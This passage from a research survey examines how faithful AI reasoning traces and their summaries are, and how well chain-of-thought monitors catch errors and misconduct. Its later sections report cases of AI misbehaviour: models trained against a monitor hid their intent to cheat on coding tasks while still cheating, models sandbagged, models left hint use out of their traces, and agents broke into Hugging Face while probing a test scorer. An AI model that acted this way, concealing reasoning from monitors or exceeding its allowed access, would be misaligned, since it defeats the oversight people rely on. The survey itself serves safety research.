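On MMLU and a set of common-sense questions, the probes predicted the answer within the first few tokens, though less accurately than the model itself when it answered without a trace. Xu and colleagues interpret this early signal as a rough impression rather than a completed plan. They also tested skipping the trace whenever the probe's confidence was high at the start. Qwen3-32B skipped 16.2% of the common-sense traces, 12.4% of the MMLU traces and none of the parity traces, and its average accuracy across all tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

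The size of the model matters too. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models in the R1 family had decodable answers earlier on MMLU.

### Text after the answer has settled

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for early answers in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven sets of reasoning problems. They mainly used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last, rather than a trained probe. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. At each step, they compared whether the model was committed with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text yet.

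The text and the internal reading agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. For example, if a model internally commits to an answer at step 4 of 10 but doesn't write it until step 10, the two disagree on steps 4 to 9 and agree on the other 40% of steps.

Agreement can also be high because the logit lens failed to detect commitment. In this example, agreement would be 90% if it detected none. Something similar may have happened on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where agreement was 90% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion version. Such a drop and recovery within one model family looks more like a flaw in the measure than a difference in how the models reason. The threshold is also low for questions with two possible answers, because an undecided model would give each a probability of 0.5 and count as committed.

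Of 168,302 detected mismatches, 58.0% were what the researchers call confabulated steps, in which the trace continues while the reading barely changes. This is a share of mismatches, not traces, so one trace with an early commitment and a long continuation can contribute many of them.

Li and colleagues tested whether these steps matter. Replacing the text of steps that fell only into this category changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced accuracy more. This is good evidence that the final answers rarely depended on that text. In another test, accuracy was 7.8 points higher when they cut the trace at such a step than when they cut it at a random one. This is weaker evidence, because these steps may tend to come late, and cutting there would then leave more of the reasoning in place.

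Their evidence that the early reading itself drives the answer is less convincing. Removing the part of the activations that corresponds to the answer's token changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, but that figure comes from 20 questions and the most effective strength they tried. The effect was also largest in late layers, where the removal lowers the token's probability almost by construction, whether or not the model had settled on the answer earlier.

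### Steps that readers think matter

Readers often assume that they can tell from the text which steps decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on mathematics problems. They stopped a model after each step of its written reasoning, had it continue 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step a after the earlier text s is the change in this probability:

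importance = P(original answer | s, a) − P(original answer | s).

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two very similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first had no effect on the probability, but the second led the model to find a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Few steps had a clear effect. In the main experiment, which used solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points with high confidence. The share was lower with thinking on. These figures may undercount small contributions, because an estimate from 50 continuations has a standard error of up to 7 points, and 20 steps that each add 3 points could each look unimportant when measured separately.

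The readers in this experiment were language models, and the best one without special training scored about one-ninth of the highest score that the noise in the estimates allowed. The researchers then trained models to find important steps. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked most important, 55–60% were important in solutions with a wrong answer, but only 8–16% in solutions with a right one. The models may have done better on wrong answers partly because the important step was often the one that stated the final answer.

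Du and colleagues point out that a step can be logically necessary and still have an importance of zero. In the example with 1071 and 462, the second division is essential, but if the model is certain to write it correctly after the first, writing it doesn't raise the chance of reaching 21. A reader can't predict the score from the trace alone, because the score depends on what else the model might have written.

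### Whether the rest of the trace is for show

Even if a probe can read the answer early, the remaining text may still matter because later steps can correct that answer. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 on which R1 first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe reached 90% confidence in the resulting answer. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the trace, and both the reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

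Such corrections are uncommon on easy questions. Stopping R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA.) For a model that gets 90% of questions right, keeping 97% of its accuracy means losing nearly 3 correct answers per 100 questions. A check that changes 3 answers in 100 looks superfluous in the other 97 traces, but the model can't identify those traces in advance.

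Expressions of doubt also seem somewhat connected to the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues found about 2 reconsiderations, realisations or reversals per 100 steps in MMLU traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5 in the rest. They claim in their abstract that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's reading, but on these figures they still occur in confident traces, at less than half the rate. Hu and colleagues describe a similar dispute in their survey. They cite a finding from one study that reflection mostly confirms the answer, and an argument from another that it keeps the reasoning from collapsing.

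Instead of a settled answer, a probe might also detect an early guess that usually turns out right but that the model doesn't rely on. This is less likely for Boppana and colleagues' probes because they also worked on GPQA after training only on MMLU questions, and because forced answers gave similar results. But forcing an answer makes the model compute one on the spot, so it shows what the model can already answer, not whether it had already settled on one.

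A high chance of success at the first step also doesn't mean the model already has the answer. Du and colleagues found that with thinking on, Qwen3-1.7B was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with thinking off. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". But the continuations they counted included the rest of the written reasoning. A model that reliably carries out three divisions will almost always reach 21, even if it has not computed 21 when it starts.

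An experimenter can therefore only show that text is superfluous by changing it and finding that the answers stay the same, as Li and colleagues did. Their result and the early-stopping results support the view that much of the trace has no effect on most answers to recall questions. The parity results rule out this conclusion for problems the model can't solve in a single pass.

### What outsiders can test

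The experiments differ in the access they require:

| Experiment | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Compare answers with reasoning on and off | A setting that turns reasoning off |
| Have another model predict the answer from the trace | The raw trace |
| Cut or edit a trace, or resample from one of its steps | Control over the text that the model continues |
| Train probes, block attention or compute sensitivities | The model's weights |

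An API user who gets the raw trace, as with DeepSeek's models, can give it to an open model with and without the original prompt. If adding the prompt greatly improves the open model's prediction of the answer, the trace probably leaves something out. The user should first delete any sentence that states the answer, since otherwise almost every trace will seem sufficient. Jia and colleagues suggest this kind of test for models whose weights are unavailable, but warn that it can't show whether the original model's answer depended on the trace. Removing the trace shows how much the open model depends on it, which may have little to do with how the original model found its answer.

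Pasting an altered trace into a new prompt tests how the model treats reasoning that someone else supplies, so it doesn't replace editing the original trace. Lowering the thinking budget differs from cutting a trace short, because the model may reason differently from the start.

The contrast between recall and multi-step problems appears in several open models and with different methods, so closed models probably show it too. The exact figures probably don't carry over, since even R1 and GPT-OSS gave very different values on GPQA. Sharing a developer doesn't make GPT-OSS a reliable stand-in for OpenAI's hosted models. If stronger models can answer harder questions in a single pass, more of the text in their traces may be unnecessary, but only the companies that hold the weights can measure this directly.

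## What reasoning summaries keep and lose

Most of the trace experiments described so far used raw traces, but users of the leading closed models usually see only a summary. If the summary leaves out an admission or a mistake, the user has no original to compare it with.

### What each provider returns

The table lists what four providers return. The Google entries come from Google's *Gemini thinking*, as of June 2026, and its September Japanese edition, *Gemini の思考*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

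| Provider | What the user can read | What else the API returns | Documentation from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, on request | A separate count of reasoning tokens, and an encrypted block if OpenAI doesn't store the response | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | A summary, which newer models return only on request | An encrypted block, and a token total that includes the reasoning | November 2026 |
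| Google | A summary, on request | An encrypted block, and a separate count of reasoning tokens | June and September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | The chain of thought, in a separate field | A token total that includes the reasoning | Mid-2026 |

The encrypted block contains the hidden reasoning. The user's software sends the block back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier work.

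Comparing the API's reasoning token count with the summary's length shows how much shorter the summary is, but not what it leaves out. If the API counts 8,000 reasoning tokens and the summary has 400, the summary is 95% shorter, though much of the missing text could be repetition. A summary's length is also a poor guide to how much the model reasoned, because Google applies its thinking levels and budgets to the raw trace, not the summary.

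Whether Anthropic's API returns raw traces depends on the model and the date. Amazon Web Services, which also sells access to Claude, states in *Differences in thinking across model versions* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full thinking and Claude 4 models return a summary. Anthropic's *extended thinking* already described summaries for Claude 4 in June 2025. A list that describes Anthropic's API as returning raw reasoning is therefore accurate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but not for later models.

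Access has narrowed since then. When Anthropic released Claude 4, it said that only about 5% of traces were long enough to need condensing, so early users probably read a lot of raw text. In January 2026, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, customers had to ask their account team for the full thinking of Claude 4 models. In April, Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* listed Claude Mythos Preview as returning no thinking text unless the user requested a summary. By November, the same default applied to Claude Opus 4.7 and all newer models, and no display setting returned the raw trace.

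Software that connects to several providers can hide these differences. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'* describes a library that puts reasoning text from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into the same field, "reasoning_content". A researcher using it could unknowingly compare DeepSeek's raw traces with summaries of Claude's.

### Missing summaries and mixed text

Some requests return no summary even when the user asks for one. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, users complained that o3 often omitted the summary. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff called this "known and expected" for some requests, particularly those that include tools. Google also returns no summary when the model has reasoned very little.

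How a researcher handles missing summaries affects the measured admission rate. Suppose a model followed a hint in 1,000 cases, the API returned summaries for 800 of them, and 224 of those summaries contain an admission that the model used the hint. The admission rate is 28% if the researcher counts only the returned summaries, but 22.4% if the researcher counts each missing summary as a failure to admit. If most of the missing summaries come from requests with tools, neither figure is a good estimate for agents.

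With several recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, a summary may describe a progress update instead of reasoning. These models can write such updates between tool calls as short notes for the person watching. When a user turns summaries on, Anthropic returns summaries of both in the same format, so the user can't tell them apart. A researcher might then score text the model wrote for an audience as if it were private reasoning.

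Summaries from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models are also more detailed in the first few lines than in the rest. An admission near the start of the reasoning probably has a better chance of appearing in the summary than one near the end, such as the remark about an answer key that Young quotes.

Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable substitute. Several recent Claude models may refuse, and in Young's comparison of traces with answers, most hints that appeared in the trace did not appear in the answer.

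### Why providers withhold raw traces

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for returning summaries and does not explain further. Google's guide describes what users receive but gives no reason for withholding the rest.

OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation when the user switches to another model family or a less capable model, and calls this one of its safeguards against distillation, which means training one model on another's output. It does not give distillation as the reason for hiding the reasoning text, although the same concern would apply. DeepSeek showed how useful traces are for distillation when it trained small models to imitate R1's.

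OpenAI provides the raw traces of its open gpt-oss models for analysis and safety research but advises developers not to show them to end users. The traces may contain harmful content or reveal instructions that the developer wanted to keep private.

These last two reasons are better reasons to hide traces from the general public than from researchers. A provider could give selected researchers access under an agreement, and some kind of selective access existed for Anthropic's models in the AWS arrangement for Claude 4. Distillation is a stronger reason for secrecy, because anyone who collects many raw traces could use them to train a competing model.

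### Two links that can fail

A summary can mislead its reader in two ways. The raw trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer, which is the problem that hint experiments and interventions investigate. The summary may also misrepresent the raw trace. A reader who wants to learn about the computation from a summary needs both links to hold:

computation → raw trace → summary.

In the earlier example, a model copies 21 from an answer key but writes out three correct divisions. A summariser that described this trace accurately would write that the model used Euclid's method to reach 21. The trace does not show how the model got its answer, and the summariser could not correct this from the trace alone.

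Information theory gives the general rule. Let X be the computation, C the raw trace and S the summary. If the summariser sees only C, then

I(X; S) ≤ I(X; C),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The summary can't reveal more about the computation than the trace does. If the summariser also read the prompt, it could notice the key and guess that the model had used it. The guess might be right, but it would be based on the prompt and not on any record of what the model did.

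The second link can fail even when the trace mentions the key. If the raw trace contains the remark "the key gives 21, so the working should end there", a summariser might condense this to "I checked the result against the expected value". The summary still alludes to the key, but it makes the model seem to have verified its answer when it had let the key determine it. A summariser can also correct an arithmetic slip, leave out a false start or put the steps in a tidier order. These changes make the summary easier to read than the trace, and may make its reasoning more valid.

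An example in OpenAI's guide shows how hard such changes are to detect. A user asks for the capital of France, and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris." The summary mentions the city's history and art and describes a wish to add a hint of its charm, but the answer contains none. The model may have considered the idea and dropped it, or the summariser may have made it up, and only the raw trace could show which.

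Anthropic also never passes the summary to the model that does the thinking, so the summary plays no part in producing the answer. Editing a summary and sending it back therefore cannot carry out the interventions on traces described earlier. When the user has left summaries off, Anthropic ignores any text in the field where the summary would go and restores the original reasoning from the encrypted block.

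### How the two losses combine

The following invented numbers show how the losses combine. Suppose that 40% of a model's raw traces include an admission that it used a hint, and that summaries keep 70% of those admissions. Then 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% of the summaries include an admission. The result would be the same if 28% of the raw traces included an admission and the summaries kept all of them.

| Model (hypothetical) | Raw traces that admit the hint | Admissions that summaries keep | Summaries that admit the hint |
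|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| B | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| C | 35% | 90% | 31.5% |

Someone reading only the summaries would rank model C as more open than model A, although A's raw traces admit the hint more often. This could easily happen in a comparison between companies, because each uses its own summariser. An improvement in one company's summariser could also look like a change in its model. If A's summaries began to keep 90% of admissions, the admission rate in those summaries would rise from 28% to 36% with no change in the raw traces.

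Summaries can add admissions as well as remove them. Let a be the share of raw traces with an admission, k the share of those admissions that summaries keep, and e the share of the other traces whose summaries wrongly contain one. The observed rate r is

r = ak + (1 − a)e.

For model A with e = 5%, this gives 28% + 3% = 31%. A researcher who knew k and e could rearrange the formula to recover the rate in the raw traces:

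a = (r − e) / (k − e).

If the summariser never adds an admission that the raw trace lacks, the rate of admissions in summaries is a lower bound on the rate in raw traces. A high rate in summaries is then good evidence that admissions of the hint are common in raw traces. A low rate is ambiguous, because 28% in summaries could mean 28% in raw traces, 40%, or 56% if summaries keep only half of the admissions.

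The values of k and e also depend on the scoring rule. The condensed remark about an "expected value" might count as a mention of the key, but would not count as an admission that the model relied on it. A summariser could therefore keep most mentions of the key but lose most admissions of reliance.

### Comparing summaries with raw traces

Measuring k and e requires both the reasoning trace and its summary for the same request, and users of closed models don't normally have both. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues compared individual examples qualitatively in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) and reported that the hidden traces were more detailed than the providers' own summaries.

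A shorter text nearly always has less detail, so a more useful measurement would be how often summaries keep a particular kind of statement. Researchers can simulate this with an open model by running a hint experiment on gpt-oss or R1, having another model summarise each raw trace, and using the same judge to score both versions. The two sets of scores would give k and e for that summariser.

Such an experiment would need a fairly large sample. With 100 traces that contain an admission, an estimated k of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the true value could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. If 28% of summaries contained an admission and none were invented, the admission rate in the raw traces would be between about 35% and 46%.

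This would measure the researchers' own summariser and only simulate a provider's. A provider may summarise with a different model and instructions, and its traces may be longer than an open model's or differ in style. Since the provider has both the traces and the summaries, it could easily measure its own summariser and publish the two rates without releasing any traces.

Indirect evidence suggests that summarising traces well is difficult. Du and colleagues found that language models were poor at identifying from the text which steps had changed the chance of reaching the answer. A summariser working from the same text faces the same problem. It may keep plans and conclusions, which are easy to recognise, but drop the short remark that led the model to change direction. Du and colleagues did not test summarisers, so this is an inference.

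Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, argue that interfaces such as ChatGPT remove context that readers need to verify the reasoning. Their system splits a trace into sentences, checks factual claims by web search, and uses a logic solver to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. In one of their examples, a model calculates how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025, but uses 1992 as the launch year instead of 1990. A summary saying only that the model looked up the launch year and subtracted it from 2025 would describe a sound method and hide the wrong date.

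Their survey of nine experienced users also shows why people want summaries. The participants read one trace that contained errors, and several complained that it was too long or had no summary. They asked for shorter formats that highlight assumptions and turning points. The researchers' system gives an overview but lets the user open the original text behind it. This avoids most of the problem with providers' summaries, because a reader who doubts the overview can check it against the original.

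### Which models researchers can study

Researchers who want raw traces need models that provide them, and most of the outside studies of traces described earlier used open models. Outside researchers therefore examine the strongest closed models least, although the developers of those models can monitor the raw traces.

The evidence becomes dated quickly. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, is the last Claude model whose full trace ordinary API users could read. Claude Haiku 4.5 returns only summaries, so a study that scores its reasoning through the API measures both how faithful the trace is and how much of it the summary keeps. Comparing that score with the 25% admission rate that Anthropic measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be misleading. If a newer model admitted hints just as often but its summaries kept only 70% of the admissions, its rate would appear to have fallen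 to 17.5%.

Default settings make the selection stronger. A benchmark that stores agent runs from Claude Opus 5.5 without turning summaries on keeps no readable reasoning from that model. A later search of the stored reasoning for signs of cheating can find them only for models that returned reasoning text by default.

The open models in these studies are also less varied than you would expect from their number, because several experiments used R1 or models distilled from it. A tendency specific to R1 could therefore appear in many results. Even so, admission rates in Young's experiment varied so widely that their average is little help in estimating the rate for any particular closed model.

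The bias could go in either direction. Stronger models can probably do more in a single forward pass, so their traces may leave out more. But a company that shows its traces to users has a reason to train them to look presentable, as DeepSeek did when it rewarded R1 for keeping to one language. A company that hides its traces has less reason to do this, so its raw traces might be more candid. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to run the same experiments on raw traces from both kinds of model.

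## How well reasoning traces expose errors and misconduct

A reader with the raw trace can search it for mistakes or signs of misconduct. Mistakes are easier to find because the reader only has to check the steps, whereas a model that cheats may leave no sign of it in the trace.

### Solutions inside Claude's traces

Shojaee and colleagues used their puzzle simulator to check the intermediate solutions in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces as well as its final answers. They could do this because the prompts asked for a complete list of moves for each solution the model considered. For each list, they recorded its position in the trace, whether it was correct and, if not, where the first error occurred.

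On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and mostly found the correct one late. On hard puzzles, it never found a correct solution and often stuck to a wrong one from early in the trace. For the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles with up to four disks counted as easy, five to seven as medium, and eight or more as hard.

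Shojaee and colleagues describe the extra attempts on easy puzzles as overthinking that wastes computation. They recorded each unique solution, which may exaggerate the effect. If they counted repeats only once, and a model found the right solution, tried two alternatives and then returned to the right one, the count would include the two late wrong solutions but not the return. The model's final answers to easy puzzles were mostly correct, so it usually didn't abandon the right solution after finding it.

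The simulator can detect a wrong final answer without the trace, but the trace helps show how the model failed. Claude's traces contain no sign that it found correct solutions to the hard puzzles and then reported different ones. Few other tasks can be checked this clearly. Shojaee and colleagues acknowledge that a program may not be able to validate each step in less structured subjects.

### Locating the faulty step

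ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues' system combining web searches with a logic solver, looks for faulty steps in reasoning traces written in ordinary text. A language model sorts a trace's sentences by role, such as planning or computing, and sets aside those that make no checkable claim. It then identifies which earlier sentences each remaining one depends on, so a reader can follow the errors back from a wrong answer to their origin.

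The designers preferred false alarms to missed errors, so ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if the search finds conflicting evidence or none at all, and a deduction if it relies on even a small unstated assumption. They tested it on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, in which human annotators had marked the errors. All three methods in the table used GPT-5.

| Method | Share of errors it flags (recall) | Share of flags that are errors (precision) |
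|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80.1% | 30.6% |
| Yes/no prompt for each sentence | 65.8% | 43.2% |
| Prompt adapted from a test of longer passages | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The average trace had 90 checkable sentences. If ten of them were wrong, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences and catch eight of the errors. The simple yes/no prompt would flag about 15 and catch six or seven. ReasonDiag finds one or two more errors but raises about nine more false alarms. The simple prompt scores higher on F1, a measure that balances recall and precision, at 0.470 to ReasonDiag's 0.386. Someone who must not miss an error may still prefer ReasonDiag, since checking 26 sentences is much less work than checking 90. The comparison used only 13 traces, so another set could give a different result.

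The annotators also marked errors that the model later corrected, so some of the marked errors did not affect the answer. The links between sentences help a reader find the errors that did affect it. One participant in the user study followed the links in a 97-step calculation back to a subtraction where the model had written that it must borrow from the thousands digit but had not reduced that digit. In a trace about baseball statistics, DeepSeek-R1 first wrote that it wasn't sure of some figures, then later treated them as established without checking them. Someone who read only the later part, or a summary that left out the remark, would not learn that the figures were uncertain.

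The 16 participants gave ReasonDiag an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text for comparison, so the ratings show that people liked the tool, but not that it helped them find more errors.

Checking the steps matters even when the answer is right. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) points out that a monitor that can check only conclusions will pass a flawed argument if its conclusion is correct. Giving the monitor a reference solution can mislead it if that solution is wrong. The same paper cites an experiment by Yeadon and colleagues (2026) in which models given a deliberately false solution to a physics problem marked correct work as wrong.

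### Cheating on coding tasks

A monitor for misconduct is usually a language model that reads another model's trace and flags anything suspicious. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a monitor in 2025 on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. The monitor caught more cheating when it could read the traces than when it saw only the model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor's reliability on these tasks as high. It also cites mixed results from Li and Siegel (2025) with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

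OpenAI then trained a model against the monitor, penalising the model when its trace revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to hide the intention and continued to cheat. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites this result as a reason not to penalise particular content in traces.

An example with invented numbers shows why this happens. Suppose a model earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point if the monitor flags its trace. Honest work passes 30% of the time, so it earns 0.3 points on average. Cheating earns 0 points if the trace mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. Training favours the behaviour that earns the most, so the model learns to cheat without mentioning it. After such training, a drop in flags is no longer evidence that the model cheats less.

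### How OpenAI measures monitorability

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a set of tests in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of the tests, describes three types:

- In an intervention test, the experimenters add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and the monitor judges from the trace whether it influenced the answer.
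- In a process test, the monitor looks for the steps needed to solve the task, for example the intermediate results in a proof.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final response without seeing it, such as whether the model's code cheats.

The score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, is called g-mean² and equals sensitivity times specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. Specificity is the share of cases without the property that it leaves alone. Here are some hypothetical monitors:

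| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags half of all cases at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Flags readily | 95% | 62% | 0.59 |
| Flags only clear cases | 60% | 99% | 0.59 |

Multiplying the two rates stops a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything. But monitors with very different error rates can get the same score. A company that checks millions of runs could not use a monitor that wrongly flags 38% of innocent runs, though it might accept one that wrongly flags 1%.

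Like the earlier hint experiments, intervention tests need a correction for chance. Suppose that a hint points to option C. The model chooses C in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it, so p₀ = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.8. The share of C answers that the hint must account for is at least

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.75,

or 18 of the 24. If the monitor reports the hint's influence in 12 of those 24 runs, a share of m = 0.5, then

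sensitivity = min(1, m / R) = 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that the score uses the geometric mean of two rates for specificity. If the monitor correctly reports no influence 100% of the time in one comparison and 81% in the other, the mean is √(1 × 0.81) = 0.9. The final score is then about 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6.

R is only a lower bound, because the hint may also have influenced answers that the model would have given without it. A monitor that reports 18 of the 24 runs gets a perfect sensitivity score even if the hint influenced all 24. The specificity score can also count a correct report as a false alarm. If a model seriously considers a hint before rejecting it, a monitor is right to report that the hint influenced the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues leave specificity out of their own measure because such experiments rarely identify runs that the hint did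 not influence.

Testers also have to choose the questions carefully. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's published tests to another developer's model, uses one set of responses to find questions on which the intervention has an effect and another to calculate the score. If testers used the same responses for both, they would tend to select questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect, so R would be too high and the model would seem to disclose less than it does.

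### Omissions, misses and false alarms

Misconduct can go undetected because the trace omits it or because the monitor fails to flag it. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured these failures separately on six open models. The mathematics, science and ethics questions it used contained eight kinds of cue that pointed to wrong answers, such as a user's suggestion. One language model judged whether each response mentioned the cue, and another acted as the monitor.

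Let c be the share of answers that switch to the cued option and k the share that stay the same despite the cue. Let v be the share of responses that mention the cue and f the share that the monitor flags. Yang and colleagues calculate

omissions = (1 − v) × c,
misses = (1 − f) × c,
false alarms = f × k.

They call the omissions "scheming", although leaving out a cue doesn't show that a model intended to deceive anyone. The averages over all eight cues were:

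| Model | Omissions | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 22.6% | 1.2% | 30.6% |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 19.5% | 2.8% | 44.4% |
| R1-distilled, 14B | 21.5% | 3.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 23.4% | 3.3% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 16.5% | 2.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 15.8% | 2.5% | 58.7% |

The monitor seems to miss very little, even though the models often fail to mention the cue. Yang and colleagues conclude that a monitor can detect misbehaviour that isn't mentioned in the trace, but that theirs is too sensitive. The conclusion about sensitivity is sound, but the one about detection doesn't follow from these figures, because the formulas multiply overall rates instead of counting the monitor's mistakes.

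Suppose that of 100 responses, 20 follow the cue, 60 keep the original answer and 20 switch to something else. A perfect monitor flags only the 20 that follow the cue, so f = 0.2, yet the formulas give it 16% misses (0.8 × 0.2) and 12% false alarms (0.2 × 0.6). A monitor that ignores the traces and flags 89% of responses at random gets 2.2% misses and 53% false alarms, which is close to the published result for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. The real monitor may have done much better than random flagging, but we can't tell from these figures.

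The same flaw affects their proposed improvement, a monitor that must give evidence for each flag. They score monitors by the harmonic mean of (1 − misses) and (1 − false alarms). In the example with 100 responses, a monitor that flagged nothing would score 89%. Some of the gain they report could therefore come from the new monitor flagging fewer responses.

A simpler interpretation of their data on trace length is that longer traces reveal more. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. They applied eight methods of shortening or lengthening the reasoning to the smallest Qwen3 model, and methods that produced longer output also tended to produce more mentions of the cue (a correlation of 0.63) and fewer omissions. If each method counts as one data point, a correlation of that size would occur by chance almost one time in ten. The methods also differed in more than length, since some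 made the model revise its answer or compare several attempts.

Model size had no consistent effect on miss rates or omissions. The miss rate rose with size among the models distilled from R1, which led Yang and colleagues to warn that more capable models escape monitoring more often. But among the Qwen3 models, the smallest had the highest miss rate. Omissions fell with size among the Qwen3 models and showed no clear trend among the R1-distilled models.

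### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

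METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, although the break-in alone might suggest that they were after the test answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer. With such a check, a stolen answer would not have helped them, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented one.

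The traces recorded the mistaken belief, which would have been hard to infer from a list of commands. In their traces, some agents also gave reasons for joining the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks, so a misunderstanding of the task's limits can't explain their participation. The messages support METR's account of the motive, since the attack grew out of joint projects involving the scorer.

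The account is still provisional. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". The data did not cover a small part of the activity, and the investigators could not interpret some passages of reasoning. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report and limited the number of raw excerpts in it. METR says that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

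Traces can prevent harm only if somebody reads them in time. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI believes its monitoring of traces would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system after the event, but its claim is plausible because the agents discuss their aims openly in the traces that METR describes. However, a test on past transcripts could not show how well the monitoring would work on a model that reveals less.

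### Reports of declining monitorability

OpenAI released such a model two months later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. By this OpenAI means that Astra's traces contain less evidence of its misbehaviour, according to a passage quoted in the forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*.

Shorter traces don't fully explain the decrease. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra is significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. In that comparison, the monitor had both the trace and the rest of the context. Davies and Bearman add that Astra can do many more tasks without any written reasoning, which fits the concern that stronger models need to write less down.

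OpenAI qualifies the warning by noting that its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to try, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. Astra also broke security and safety restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests. However, if a developer finds misconduct partly by reading traces, a model with less revealing traces could seem better behaved than it is. OpenAI updated the system card six days after release to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

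Other developers describe smaller changes. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon's traces "more challenging" to monitor than those of past models, but still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. OpenAI also found that Astra can control what it writes in its trace much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Such control makes deliberate concealment easier, but it isn't evidence that models do this. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the kind of control and the test.

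Outsiders can't easily check or compare these statements. Davies and Bearman found that the companies rely mainly on private tests and use different tasks and measures. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access to raw traces and publishing how much a monitor improves when it can read the trace as well as the actions.

### What a clean trace is worth

Korbak and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should preserve and monitor readable traces as one imperfect safeguard among several. The argument is strong for long schemes because a single revealing remark can be enough to expose them. If each of 20 steps in a plan has an independent 20% chance of leaving a visible sign, at least one sign appears about 99% of the time. Copying a leaked answer takes only one step, so it would leave a sign just 20% of the time, which makes simple hints a severe test. The calculation fails if the model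 has learned to leave out every sign of the plan, as it may after training against a monitor.

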